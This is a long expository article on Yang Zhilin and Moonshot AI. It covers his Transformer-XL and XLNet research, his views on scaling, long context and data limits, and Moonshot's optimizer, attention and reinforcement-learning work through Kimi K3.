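# Yang Zhilin: his research and his public views on scaling and AGI

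## Yang's education, papers and first company

Yang Zhilin (born 1992) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi language models. As a doctoral student he was a lead author of two well-known papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. His views on where AI is going matter mainly because he can act on them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest model with open weights (anyone can download, run and alter it), and at its release it performed nearly as well as the best American systems. The company's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

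A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token prediction, the usual training method, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, on a very large fixed body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to combine information from different tokens in a weighted average, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

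Yang entered Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2011 and studied under Tang Jie, who later co-founded the AI company Z.ai. He then did a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, finishing in 2019. During those years he also worked at Google Brain and Facebook AI Research. By his own account, he tried several fields before settling on language models in 2017, when they were mainly used to rank candidate transcripts in speech recognition.

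In 2016, while still a student, Yang co-founded Recurrent AI, which sold AI tools for sales teams and used Transformer-XL in its products. Five of its seven investors later brought an arbitration case in Hong Kong against Yang and Moonshot's chief technology officer, Zhang Yutao. The investors alleged that the two had started Moonshot and raised money for it without getting waivers from them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024). Moonshot's lawyers rejected the claims, as Sun (2024) reported in *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off*, and the two sides eventually settled.

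Yang also contributed to two early Chinese large models, Huawei's Pangu in 2020 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao in 2021. He was already looking for people for a new team when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023 he founded Moonshot with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Both co-founders had also been at Tsinghua (The Next Web, 2026).

### Transformer-XL

In 2018 researchers who trained Transformers on long text generally cut it into segments of a few hundred characters and treated each segment as if nothing came before it. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identified two faults in this method. The model could never use a word in one segment to help predict a word in the next. And because the segments were cut at a fixed length, often in the middle of a sentence, the model had almost no context for predicting the first few tokens of each one,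 a problem the paper called context fragmentation. Running the trained model was also wasteful, because giving each prediction a full window of context meant moving the window along by one token and recomputing everything inside it.

Their remedy was to store work already done. As a Transformer processes a segment, each layer produces a vector for every token, known as its hidden state. Transformer-XL keeps these states in memory, and when the next segment arrives, its tokens can attend to the stored states as well as to one another. For segment τ+1, layer *n* works from an extended sequence:

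$$\tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau}) \circ h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\,\right]$$

Here *h* with the subscript τ stands for the stored states of the previous segment, the small circle joins the two sequences end to end, and SG ("stop gradient") means that training treats the stored states as fixed. Treating them as fixed reduces the computation needed for training, since the learning signal does not pass back through older segments.

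The stored states already contain information from the segment before them, so the model's reach is longer than one extra segment. Take segments of four tokens and a model with three layers, and follow token 13, the first token of the fourth segment:

1. In the third layer, token 13 draws on the stored second-layer states of tokens 9 to 12.
2. The second-layer state of token 9 drew on the first-layer states of tokens 5 to 8.
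3. The first-layer state of token 5 drew on the input at tokens 1 to 4.

Information from token 1 can therefore affect what the model predicts at token 13, twelve tokens later, although no single layer reaches beyond the previous segment. That distance is the number of layers times the segment length, so each further layer would add four tokens. Without the stored states, token 13 would have no context. Stacking layers also extends the reach of other models whose attention has a limited window. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a reach of 2*n* − 1 tokens for two layers with a window of *n*.

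Storing states creates a new problem, which is position. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the original Transformer adds a code to each token for its place in the segment. Yang and Le (2019), in a Google blog post that is also called *Transformer-XL*, showed what then goes wrong. Join an old segment to a new one and the positions run 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so that two different tokens both claim to be in third place. Transformer-XL drops absolute positions and uses the distance between two tokens instead. The attention score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* becomes a sum of four terms:

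$$A_{i,j} = q_i^\top k_j + q_i^\top W R_{i-j} + u^\top k_j + v^\top W R_{i-j}$$

The vectors *q* and *k* (query and key) represent the content of the two tokens, and *R* encodes the distance between them. The first term measures how well the contents match. The second gives more weight to certain distances depending on the content of token *i*. The third and fourth give more weight to certain words and certain distances, respectively, wherever token *i* stands. Because *R* follows a fixed formula rather than a separate learned code for each distance, a model trained with a short memory can use a longer one later. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Dai and colleagues trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and tested with 1,600.

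The number of layers times the segment length gives only the maximum context a model can use, and it may use much less. The Transformer-XL paper measured actual use by testing how far back extra text still noticeably improved predictions. With equal numbers of parameters, Transformer-XL benefited from about 900 words of context and the best recurrent network, the older type of design, from 500. In a second comparison with smaller models, Transformer-XL benefited from 700 words and an ordinary Transformer from 128. The paper's headline claims of 80% and 450% longer context come from these two comparisons.

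Transformer-XL also improved prediction. The usual measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A score of 20 means that the model does as well as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely words each time. Transformer-XL lowered the best published score from 20.5 to 18.3 on WikiText-103 and from 23.7 to 21.8 on the One Billion Word benchmark. The sentences in the second benchmark are in shuffled order, so long memory should not help there, and this benchmark helped isolate the effect of fragmentation. Removing the stored states from a smaller model raised its perplexity there from 25.2 to 27.1, so a good part of the benefit came from reducing fragmentation rather than from long-range connections.

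The most quoted figure is a speed-up of 1,874 times at an attention length of 3,800. The measurement is fair, but the baseline recomputed the whole window for every token. At a length of 800, the speed-up was 363 times.

### XLNet

Five months later, in June 2019, Yang and Dai published a pre-training method. The leading method at the time was BERT, which Google had published in 2018. BERT's developers hid 15% of the tokens in a text, mostly by replacing them with a special mask symbol, and trained the model to recover them. Unlike next-token prediction, this lets the model use words on both sides of the gap, which helps with tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

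*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems with BERT's masking. The mask symbol never occurs in real text, so BERT trains on one kind of input and is used on another. BERT also predicts the hidden tokens as if they were independent of one another. In the paper's example, the first two words of "New York is a city" are hidden. BERT learns to predict "New" and "York" separately from "is a city", but not "York" from "New".

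Suppose, for example, that half the sentences of this form in the training text are about New York and half are about Los Angeles. BERT can do no better than assign probabilities of one half each to "New" and "Los" as the first word, and one half each to "York" and "Angeles" as the second. Multiplying these gives both "New York" and "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter. A model that predicts the second word using the first can correctly give "New York" a probability of one half and "New Angeles" zero.

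XLNet keeps the one-after-another prediction of ordinary language models and varies the order. A text of *T* tokens has *T*! possible orders, or 120 for this five-word sentence. Training samples an order *z* at random and asks the model to predict the tokens in that order, each from those that came earlier in it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{Z}_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\theta}\left(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_{<t}}\right)\right]$$

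Training looks for the parameters θ that give the real text the highest probability, on average over all orders. If the order is "is, a, city, New, York", the model predicts "York" from "New, is a city". In another order it predicts "New" from "York". The words stay in their places, and only the order of prediction changes. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, asked why a random order should work better than the natural one, given that people write from left to right. Random orders help because they teach the model to use any word to predict any other, while a fixed left-to-right order teaches it to use only the context on one side.

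Predicting tokens in random order causes a technical difficulty. In left-to-right prediction, the next position is always known. In a permuted order, once "is a city" is known, the next target could be the first word or the second, and a standard Transformer would produce the same probabilities for both. The model must therefore use the target's position without seeing its content. But when that token later serves as context for others, the model must use its content as well. Two-stream attention makes this possible by keeping two vectors for each token. The query stream holds the position and the preceding context, and the model uses it to make predictions. The content stream also includes the token itself, and the model uses it as context for other tokens. After pre-training, the query stream can be dropped, which leaves an ordinary Transformer-XL. Training on full permutations converged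 slowly, so Yang and colleagues had the model predict only about the last sixth of each order, where the most context is available.

They reported that XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, including question answering, sentiment analysis and document ranking. But XLNet had trained on nearly ten times as much data as BERT and processed four times as many text sequences. Within weeks, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a replication study by researchers at Facebook AI and the University of Washington, objected that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". The researchers kept BERT's architecture and masking objective, dropped a secondary objective, and trained for longer in bigger batches on more text. The resulting model scored 88.5 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, compared with 88.4 for XLNet.

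The RoBERTa paper also compared the three models when trained on roughly the same text. The middle column below is batch size multiplied by training steps.

| Model | Text | Sequences in training | Question answering (SQuAD 2.0, F1) | Inference (MNLI, % correct) | Sentiment (SST-2, % correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 256 million | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 256 million | 87.8 | 88.4 | 94.4 |
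| RoBERTa | 16 GB | about 800 million | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |

The table shows that more training with the old method improved results about as much as the new method did. But RoBERTa needed about three times as much training to match XLNet, so the table does not show that permuted order was useless.

Yang and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They trained XLNet on BERT's data with BERT's settings and compared it with the best of three BERT variants. XLNet scored higher on all 11 datasets, but its lead on SQuAD 2.0 fell from the 6 points in the table to 2.3 because this comparison used a better BERT variant. They also retrained the large XLNet with RoBERTa's settings. It scored higher than RoBERTa on most tasks, including 85.4 to 83.2 on RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school English exams.

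The XLNet paper's own breakdown shows more clearly where the gains came from. On SQuAD 2.0, with small models, BERT scored 76.3. Replacing its architecture with Transformer-XL and feeding in text in both directions, while keeping the masking objective, raised the score to 79.6. Predicting in permuted order, with a few smaller changes, raised it to 81.3. About two thirds of the improvement on that test therefore did not depend on permuted-order prediction, XLNet's central idea.

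XLNet's full training set came to about 33 billion tokens, while Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was trained on 15.5 trillion. XLNet's permuted prediction did not catch on, and the large models that followed, including Kimi, predict from left to right. Transformer-XL fared somewhat better. *Efficient Transformers*, a 2020 survey, listed it among more than a dozen designs for handling long text and described its recurrence as separate from attempts to make attention sparser. Developers have since mostly lengthened the attention window directly instead of carrying states across segments as Transformer-XL did. Its practice of encoding relative distance has become normal, though usually with other formulas.

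### The lesson from Google

Yang has said that he learned the most during a long internship at Google, where he began working on Transformer language models at the end of 2018. In a February 2024 interview with Tencent News, he said the main lesson was to free himself from "detailed woodcarving", a Chinese image for fussing over ornament. He meant inventing ever stranger architectures to lower the perplexity on a dataset of one or two million tokens. He said a researcher with ten roads ahead should decide which to take before worrying about how to brake for a pedestrian on one of them.

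Instead, he wanted a framework that is both general, so that all problems fit into it, and scalable, so that adding computing power is enough to improve it. Researchers describe this kind of improvement with scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as parameters, data and computation grow. Yang holds that nobody should look for a new algorithm where scaling can solve the problem, and that the best use of a new algorithm is to make scaling work better. He added that Google had this idea but never organised itself around it, with five people pursuing one version and five pursuing another.

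Yang's own early work included a good deal of intricate model design. The Transformer-XL paper reports a record on Penn Treebank, which has only a million training tokens, and one of the models it compares against is a 2017 design of Yang's. The dispute over RoBERTa is probably the best evidence for his lesson, since RoBERTa used a plain method with more training and caught up with the more ingenious XLNet within weeks. In another interview that month, he applied the generality test to BERT, saying that no amount of scaling would enable it to write an article. A milder version of this criticism applies to XLNet. Its objective could in principle generate text, but the XLNet paper tests it on reading, classifying and ranking, as the BERT paper had done with BERT.

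Transformer-XL does better by this standard, because it was designed to let a general method use more text. It is also the natural starting point for Yang's later claim that all problems are long-context problems. But he drew the lesson in public five years later, while running a company that was raising money to scale, and his 2019 papers do not put it in these terms.

### Interviews and talks

Yang has set out his views mostly in Chinese. The main occasions are these:

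- **February 2024:** an interview with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese technology publication, on long context and AGI. A full English translation exists.
- **February 2024:** the Tencent News interview, by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, on his career and Moonshot's first year. This too exists in full English translation.
- **November 2024:** remarks to the press at the launch of a Moonshot model for mathematical reasoning, which English readers have only in summary.
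- **Summer 2025:** a second long interview with Zhang, in Chinese. An English newsletter presented it as new in July 2026, but its subject is Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025.
- **November 2025:** a written question-and-answer session on Reddit with other Moonshot staff, in English.
- **January 2026:** a talk in Chinese at an AI meeting in Beijing, available in English only in translation or summary.
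- **March 2026:** a conference talk on how Moonshot scales its models.
- **Undated:** remarks at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. EqualOcean gives them in a one-sentence summary, to the effect that scaling is more than piling up computing power.

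## Yang's case for scaling and long context

In February 2024 Yang told Overseas Unicorn that in seventy or eighty years of AI research, the only thing that truly worked was the scaling law. When Zhang Xiaojun asked him that month how likely scaling was to ultimately fail, he answered "about 0".

Yang thought developers could scale parameters, data and user feedback as well as computation, and that each follows its own scaling law. He expected enough of the right data to eliminate even a model's false statements. But he thought a design was worth the money only if it was both general and scalable, a test he brought back from Google. In his view, diffusion, the method behind most image generators, was not general enough and would never become AGI however far anyone scaled it. He thought next-token prediction passed the test because it can handle anything that fits into a sequence of tokens.

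Some people objected that the newest models were not really scaling. Yang replied that there are two scaling laws, one for mixture-of-experts models and one for models without experts. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so it can hold far more parameters for the same computation per token. Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, also changes the terms of scaling by increasing the supply of training data. Yang said that every developer follows the scaling law and that they compete by changing its terms.

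A simplified formula shows what is at stake:

$$L \approx A\,(eC)^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the model's error, *C* is the computation spent on training, *e* is the efficiency of the method, and *A* is a constant. Doubling *e* has the same effect on the error as doubling *C*. The exponent α is small. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05, and at that value doubling the computation lowers the error by only 3.4%. Scaling is therefore reliable but expensive, so a company with less money than OpenAI has to care about *e*.

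### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and once a co-author of Yang's, rejected this approach. He wrote that month that modelling the world by generating pixels was wasteful and "doomed to failure". He argued that generation works for text because text consists of a finite number of symbols, so a model can give each candidate a probability, whereas nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. Zhang also asked Yang about LeCun's broader view that language models cannot learn true knowledge of the real world.

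Yang answered that prediction is compression. If a model gives a token the probability *p*, a computer can store that token in log₂(1/*p*) bits. Yang's example was a question about the capital of China, where a good model gives the first character of "Beijing" a probability above 99%. Storing that character takes less than 0.02 bits, while a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Better prediction therefore always means a smaller file. Transformer-XL's gain in perplexity on Wikipedia text, for instance, saved about 0.16 bits per word. The file shrinks only if the model has found regularities in the data. Yang said that a model that compressed video well enough could explain everything in the world that has an explanation. He also doubted that a model unable to generate could compress well.

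The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact, but it does not answer LeCun's objection about efficiency. Most of the bits in a video describe details such as leaves, ripples and camera noise, and a model trained to compress video will use much of its capacity on them. LeCun would rather have a model predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out such detail. Yang conceded part of this when he said that a model should learn the shape of a drinking glass and leave its colour to chance. LeCun had exempted text from his argument about generation, and Moonshot's later successes are mostly in text, code and image understanding. Those successes are good evidence for next-token prediction in those areas, but they hardly test Yang's claim about video and physical action.

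### "All problems are long-context problems"

Yang applied the same reasoning to context length. He told Overseas Unicorn that every change of architecture had essentially lengthened the context a model could effectively use. By his figures, word2vec, a 2013 method that learned word meanings from neighbouring words, had a context of 5. Recurrent networks raised that to 20, LSTMs (an improved kind of recurrent network) to several tens, and the Transformer to several thousand. He said a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems. A model with that much memory, in his view, could read everything on a hard drive and would amount to a new kind of computer.

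A rival explanation of this history is that Transformers could be scaled far more efficiently, whatever their context, because they process all the tokens of a training text at once, while a recurrent network has to take them one after another. In a talk at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Yang defended his version by comparing the two designs. According to the summary in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he argued that the Transformer's main advantage over the LSTM is in long sequences, where its error is much lower. That supports his account of why the Transformer predicts better, though more efficient training may still explain why it spread.

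Yang says he chose long context when he founded Moonshot. In October 2023 the company's first assistant, Kimi, accepted 200,000 Chinese characters, several times the limit of the longest-context version of GPT-4 at the time. Long context worked well as a product choice, and people used Kimi in ways Moonshot had not planned, such as sorting fifty job applications.

A long context window is less useful if the model cannot use what is in it. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, tests models with a question that shares no key words with the one fact needed to answer it, which is hidden in a long text. For example, the text may say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, though all had advertised limits of at least 128,000.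 GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

These results count against judging a model by its advertised window, which Yang did not do. He said in both interviews that length means little by itself and that accuracy has to improve with it, which is what he meant by "lossless". But the results weaken his forecast, because they show that accuracy does not automatically come with length.

A newer result raises a different doubt about the slogan that lossless long context is everything. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, gives two scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. K3 scored 90.4 with its full window of a million tokens and no other help, and 91.2 when the software condensed the history each time it reached 300,000 tokens, so keeping the full history gave no advantage. Web search may favor summaries, though, since most of what a model reads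 there is irrelevant.

### Has fine-tuning faded?

Yang also predicted that fine-tuning might eventually disappear. He said that the value of AI lies in personalisation, and that a model that can read a user's whole history and follow long instructions needs no separate training for that user, because the history provides the personalisation.

Yang's forecast has held up well for individual users. Chat assistants now mostly adapt to a person by putting stored notes and earlier conversations into the context, not by training a model for each customer. But fine-tuning is still used for other purposes. Moonshot mentions a supervised fine-tuning stage for K3 in its launch post. Li (2026), in *2026 Zhongguancun Forum*, reported that the American coding company Cursor had acknowledged building a flagship model by developing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. Researchers are also still working on the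 technique, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares ways of doing it. So far the forecast does not fit the adaptation of models to a trade or a product, but it was for the long run and may yet come true.

Yang thought that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, might also become unnecessary, because a model with unlimited context could read raw bytes. K3 still works in tokens, and Moonshot charges for it by the token. Ordinary English text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens, so dropping the tokenizer would use up context that developers want for other things.

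### From more data to better use of it

In February 2024, Yang expected the supply of training text to run short that year. He said images and video would postpone the problem by a year or two. In his view, synthetic data was fairly easy to produce for limited problems such as mathematics and code, but nobody yet had a complete solution for general ones. He compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord, and said the next generation would have to unplug the data cord.

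By November his tone had changed. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* (2024) quotes him as saying that scaling had plateaued and that more computation might no longer help directly, because good data was scarce. He said the internet had accumulated a limited amount of text in over twenty years. He thought pre-training had room for another half to one generation of models and expected the focus to move to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. He still called this scaling, though by different means. Asked whether a design other than the Transformer would help, he said no, because he saw no fundamental problem with the Transformer.

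In 2025 Yang described the data wall, the shortage of good new text, as a fact. He made a priority of token efficiency, which is how much ability a model gains from each token of training data. If the supply of text is fixed, learning twice as much from each token is worth about as much as having twice the text.

Computing power was also scarce. In February 2024 Yang was "quite confident" of reaching 10²⁶ operations for a training run within a year. Kimi K2 used 32 billion parameters for each of its 15.5 trillion training tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of his figure. Moonshot therefore had strong reasons to look for efficiency, whatever Yang thought about data.

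### Muon

The optimizer is the procedure for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the error. Adam, the standard optimizer for about a decade, treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that all parameters move at roughly similar speeds. AdamW, the version most developers use, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

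Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as what they are, a matrix. A step goes like this:

1. Keep a running average *M* of the gradient matrix.
2. Treat *M* as a sum of separate directions of change, each with a strength. In mathematical terms, *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, with the strengths in Σ.
3. Set all the strengths to 1, which leaves *O* = *UV*ᵀ. If the strengths were 10, 1 and 0.1, the first direction no longer gets a hundred times as much change as the third.
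4. Move the parameters by a small multiple of *O*.

Step 3 is meant to stop a few dominant directions from taking up all the learning. Computing it exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

The method did well on small models, but its advantage shrank when Moonshot tried larger ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a paper with Yang among its authors, made two repairs. Some parameters had grown too large for the computer's number format to hold precisely, so they added AdamW's weight decay. They also found that Muon changes large matrices too little: for a matrix with *a* rows and *b* columns, the typical change is 1/√max(*a*, *b*), or 1/64 if the longer side is 4,096. They corrected for this and matched the step size to AdamW's:

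$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\,\sqrt{\max(a,b)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. The Moonshot team reported that, with these changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. Yang has described this as a doubling of token efficiency. However, halving the training text halves the computation only if model size is fixed, and in the paper's comparison model size and training text grew together.

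Outside tests mostly found smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned and compared eleven optimizers. The best of the newer ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for models of 1.2 billion. The researchers attributed many claims of twofold gains to badly tuned baselines. Changing one setting in a widely used recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. They also cited Moonshot's paper as an example of using the same values for settings that both optimizers share, which can favour the new one.

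Qiu and colleagues answered that Muon's advantage shrinks because the settings are adjusted wrongly as models grow. With their rules, the advantage stayed at about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It quickly vanished with the wrong rules, among which they count Moonshot's way of matching AdamW's step size. They say careful teams disagree so much because, with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in error looks like a 40% difference in computation.

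Other results are mixed. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needed 48–52% of AdamW's computation and that this advantage did not shrink at larger sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) measured tokens directly and found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the original Muon did worse as models got larger, while Moonshot's version stayed consistent. Two other optimizers beat both on the larger models.

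So Muon is probably better than AdamW, but a well-tuned comparison would probably show less than a doubling. None of these tests used a model close to the size of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so they don't establish how much Muon saved there. Moonshot did successfully train K2 with Muon, after adding a further correction, QK-Clip, to keep attention scores from growing out of control. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), competitors have since adopted Muon, with Zhipu using it to pre-train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek using it for V4.

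### Kimi Linear and attention residuals

Full attention takes more memory and computation as context grows, because the model stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. A text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons, so the billion-token context that Yang imagined would be impractical with full attention alone.

Kimi Linear, an experimental model that Moonshot released in October 2025, replaces full attention in most of its layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer looks up the value stored for the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in only the difference, while older information gradually fades. At a million tokens, the design cut memory use by up to 75% and produced output up to six times as fast, according to DeepLearning.AI's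 *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot reported that the model, which has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts.

Some outside support came in November 2026, when *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported that Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. However, it replaced another method that also has a fixed-size memory, so the test does not confirm that it outperforms full attention. The test models also kept full attention in a quarter of their layers.

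A fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Kimi Delta Attention shares this limit with the recurrent networks that the Transformer replaced, and it relies on the remaining full-attention layers for exact recall. Yang's approach to longer context now involves some of the loss that his 2024 slogan ruled out.

Attention residuals change how information passes between layers. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total with equal weight, so any one layer's contribution is diluted in a deep model. With attention residuals, each layer learns which earlier layers to draw on, much as attention does with earlier tokens. Yang calls this turning attention by 90 degrees, from the time axis to the depth axis, and puts the overhead at 2%. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka identifies attention residuals as the only component change in K3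 that isn't meant to make the model more efficient to run.

These projects are hard to reconcile with Yang's view in November 2024 that architecture was not the problem, or with his old warning against researchers who devise ever stranger designs. His defence would be that he always judged new methods by whether they made scaling work better. That is fair to what he said in 2024, but almost any improvement that still works at large scale would pass this test.

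### Energy into intelligence

At the Zhongguancun Forum on 25 March 2026, Yang said that building large models is in essence turning more energy into intelligence. He added that scaling is a matter of how efficiently a developer makes that conversion, not of brute force. He named Adam, standard residual connections and attention as standards about ten years old that are now open to challenge. This description resembles his 2024 image of a black box that would run on its power cord alone, but it puts more emphasis on how well the box works.

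Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, is the main test of the idea so far. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, a context of a million tokens, and both Kimi Delta Attention and attention residuals. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot puts its scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, and told Zhang Xiaohui (2026), in *From Catching Up to "Reaching High"*, that the focus had not been simply on adding parameters. The launch post admits that K3 trailed the two best American models overall, but the gaps were mostly small:

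| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Expert questions, no tools (HLE-Full) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

K3 also suggests that Yang gave up on pre-training too soon. He had given pre-training another half to one generation. Twenty months later, Moonshot was on its second new generation, and the K3 technical report argued that pre-training had to catch up, according to the newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

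The main question is whether such gains come from scale itself or from new methods that make scaling more effective. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, over three times as many as K2. If Moonshot trained it on at least as much text, *C* in the formula above more than tripled, while Moonshot estimates that *e* rose by a factor of 2.5. On those figures, scale supplied somewhat more than half of the improvement. The two contributions overlap, however, because part of the rise in *e* comes from a sparser mixture of experts, which is also a way to add parameters.

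Both halves fit what Yang said in 2024, but they have different consequences for Moonshot. A better method helps a company with few chips only until its rivals adopt it, as Zhipu and DeepSeek did with Muon. After that, the company with more computing power is ahead again. Yang seems to expect something like this. He said in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* that the long-run bottleneck may be how quickly a company can build "token factories", and he pointed to energy costs and computing infrastructure as decisive.

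## Yang's turn to reinforcement learning and agents

In the Overseas Unicorn interview, which ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* dates to 21 February 2024, Yang said that by 2025 or 2026 most of a model's computation would be used on data the model itself had generated. Developers might then use ten times as much computation for inference (running a model to produce output) as for training. He summed this up as "inference is training", since the output would be new training data and would not serve users.

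He expected two benefits. He thought generating alignment data could cut its cost by several orders of magnitude. This data, the examples and human judgements that teach a model how to behave, costs far more than ordinary text. He also thought energy would become less of a constraint, because developers can spread inference over many sites. That month he told Zhang Xiaojun that AI able to improve continuously without human data was two to three years away, possibly less.

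Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A model that trained once on every token it produced would therefore use about three times as much computation for training as for inference. To reach Yang's ten-to-one ratio of inference to training computation, it would have to produce about thirty tokens for each one it trained on.

Published figures for 2025 vary widely. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, about 5% of what it had reported for V3 itself. By December, its spending on the later stages of training V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. xAI said in July that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pre-training. Few developers publish how they divide computation between the two, so the forecast for 2026 is hard to check. Yang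 was right about the direction but, at least for 2025, probably expected the amount too soon.

Moonshot's own model of July 2025, K2, still depended heavily on human data. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how Moonshot had a model rewrite good texts in different styles, so that K2 could train on the same facts repeatedly without memorising the wording. An early version of K2 scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original texts, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. But Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice, and the report lists factual errors among the obstacles to extending the method. K2 also learned from GitHub issues, tests that programmers had written for their own code, and questions written by experts.

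### k0-math and the hundred examples

By November 2024 Yang had settled on RL as the main way to get past the data wall. On 16 November, when he presented k0-math, Moonshot's model for mathematical reasoning, he argued that people cannot write out the correct reasoning for every question. With RL, he said, they might label 100 examples, and the model would do the rest by thinking for itself. He considered mathematics the best place to train this ability.

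Yang admitted that the difficulty then moves to the reward model, the program that scores the attempts. He told reporters, in the exchange KrASIA published, that a model has to know whether each thought is right or wrong. He also saw an advantage for a smaller company. Pre-training budgets that rose from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion in successive years might not be sustainable, he argued, while RL was starting from a lower base, so computing power would not be the bottleneck for a long time. That advantage shrinks as other companies scale up RL too, and Grok 4 suggests that this began within eight months.

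In Moonshot's own tests, k0-math beat OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview on three sets of Chinese exam questions and on MATH, a standard collection of problems. On two harder sets of competition problems, OMNI-MATH and AIME, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores. Yang showed k0-math trying eight or nine approaches to a problem, all of which failed, and then combining two or three of them into a correct solution.

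The same tendency led k0-math to reason more than necessary on easy questions. When it was asked for 1 + 1, its reasoning covered the possibility of a trick question, an example with two apples, and a check using hours as the unit before it answered 2. Yang wanted the model to learn how much reasoning a problem needs, and for the time being planned to let users choose which model to use.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5

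Two months later Moonshot published the method behind its next reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The report presents RL as a way for a model to increase its own training data by exploring. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes *k* attempts at a problem, each a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, the checker runs the code on test cases.
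3. Training makes the attempts that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.
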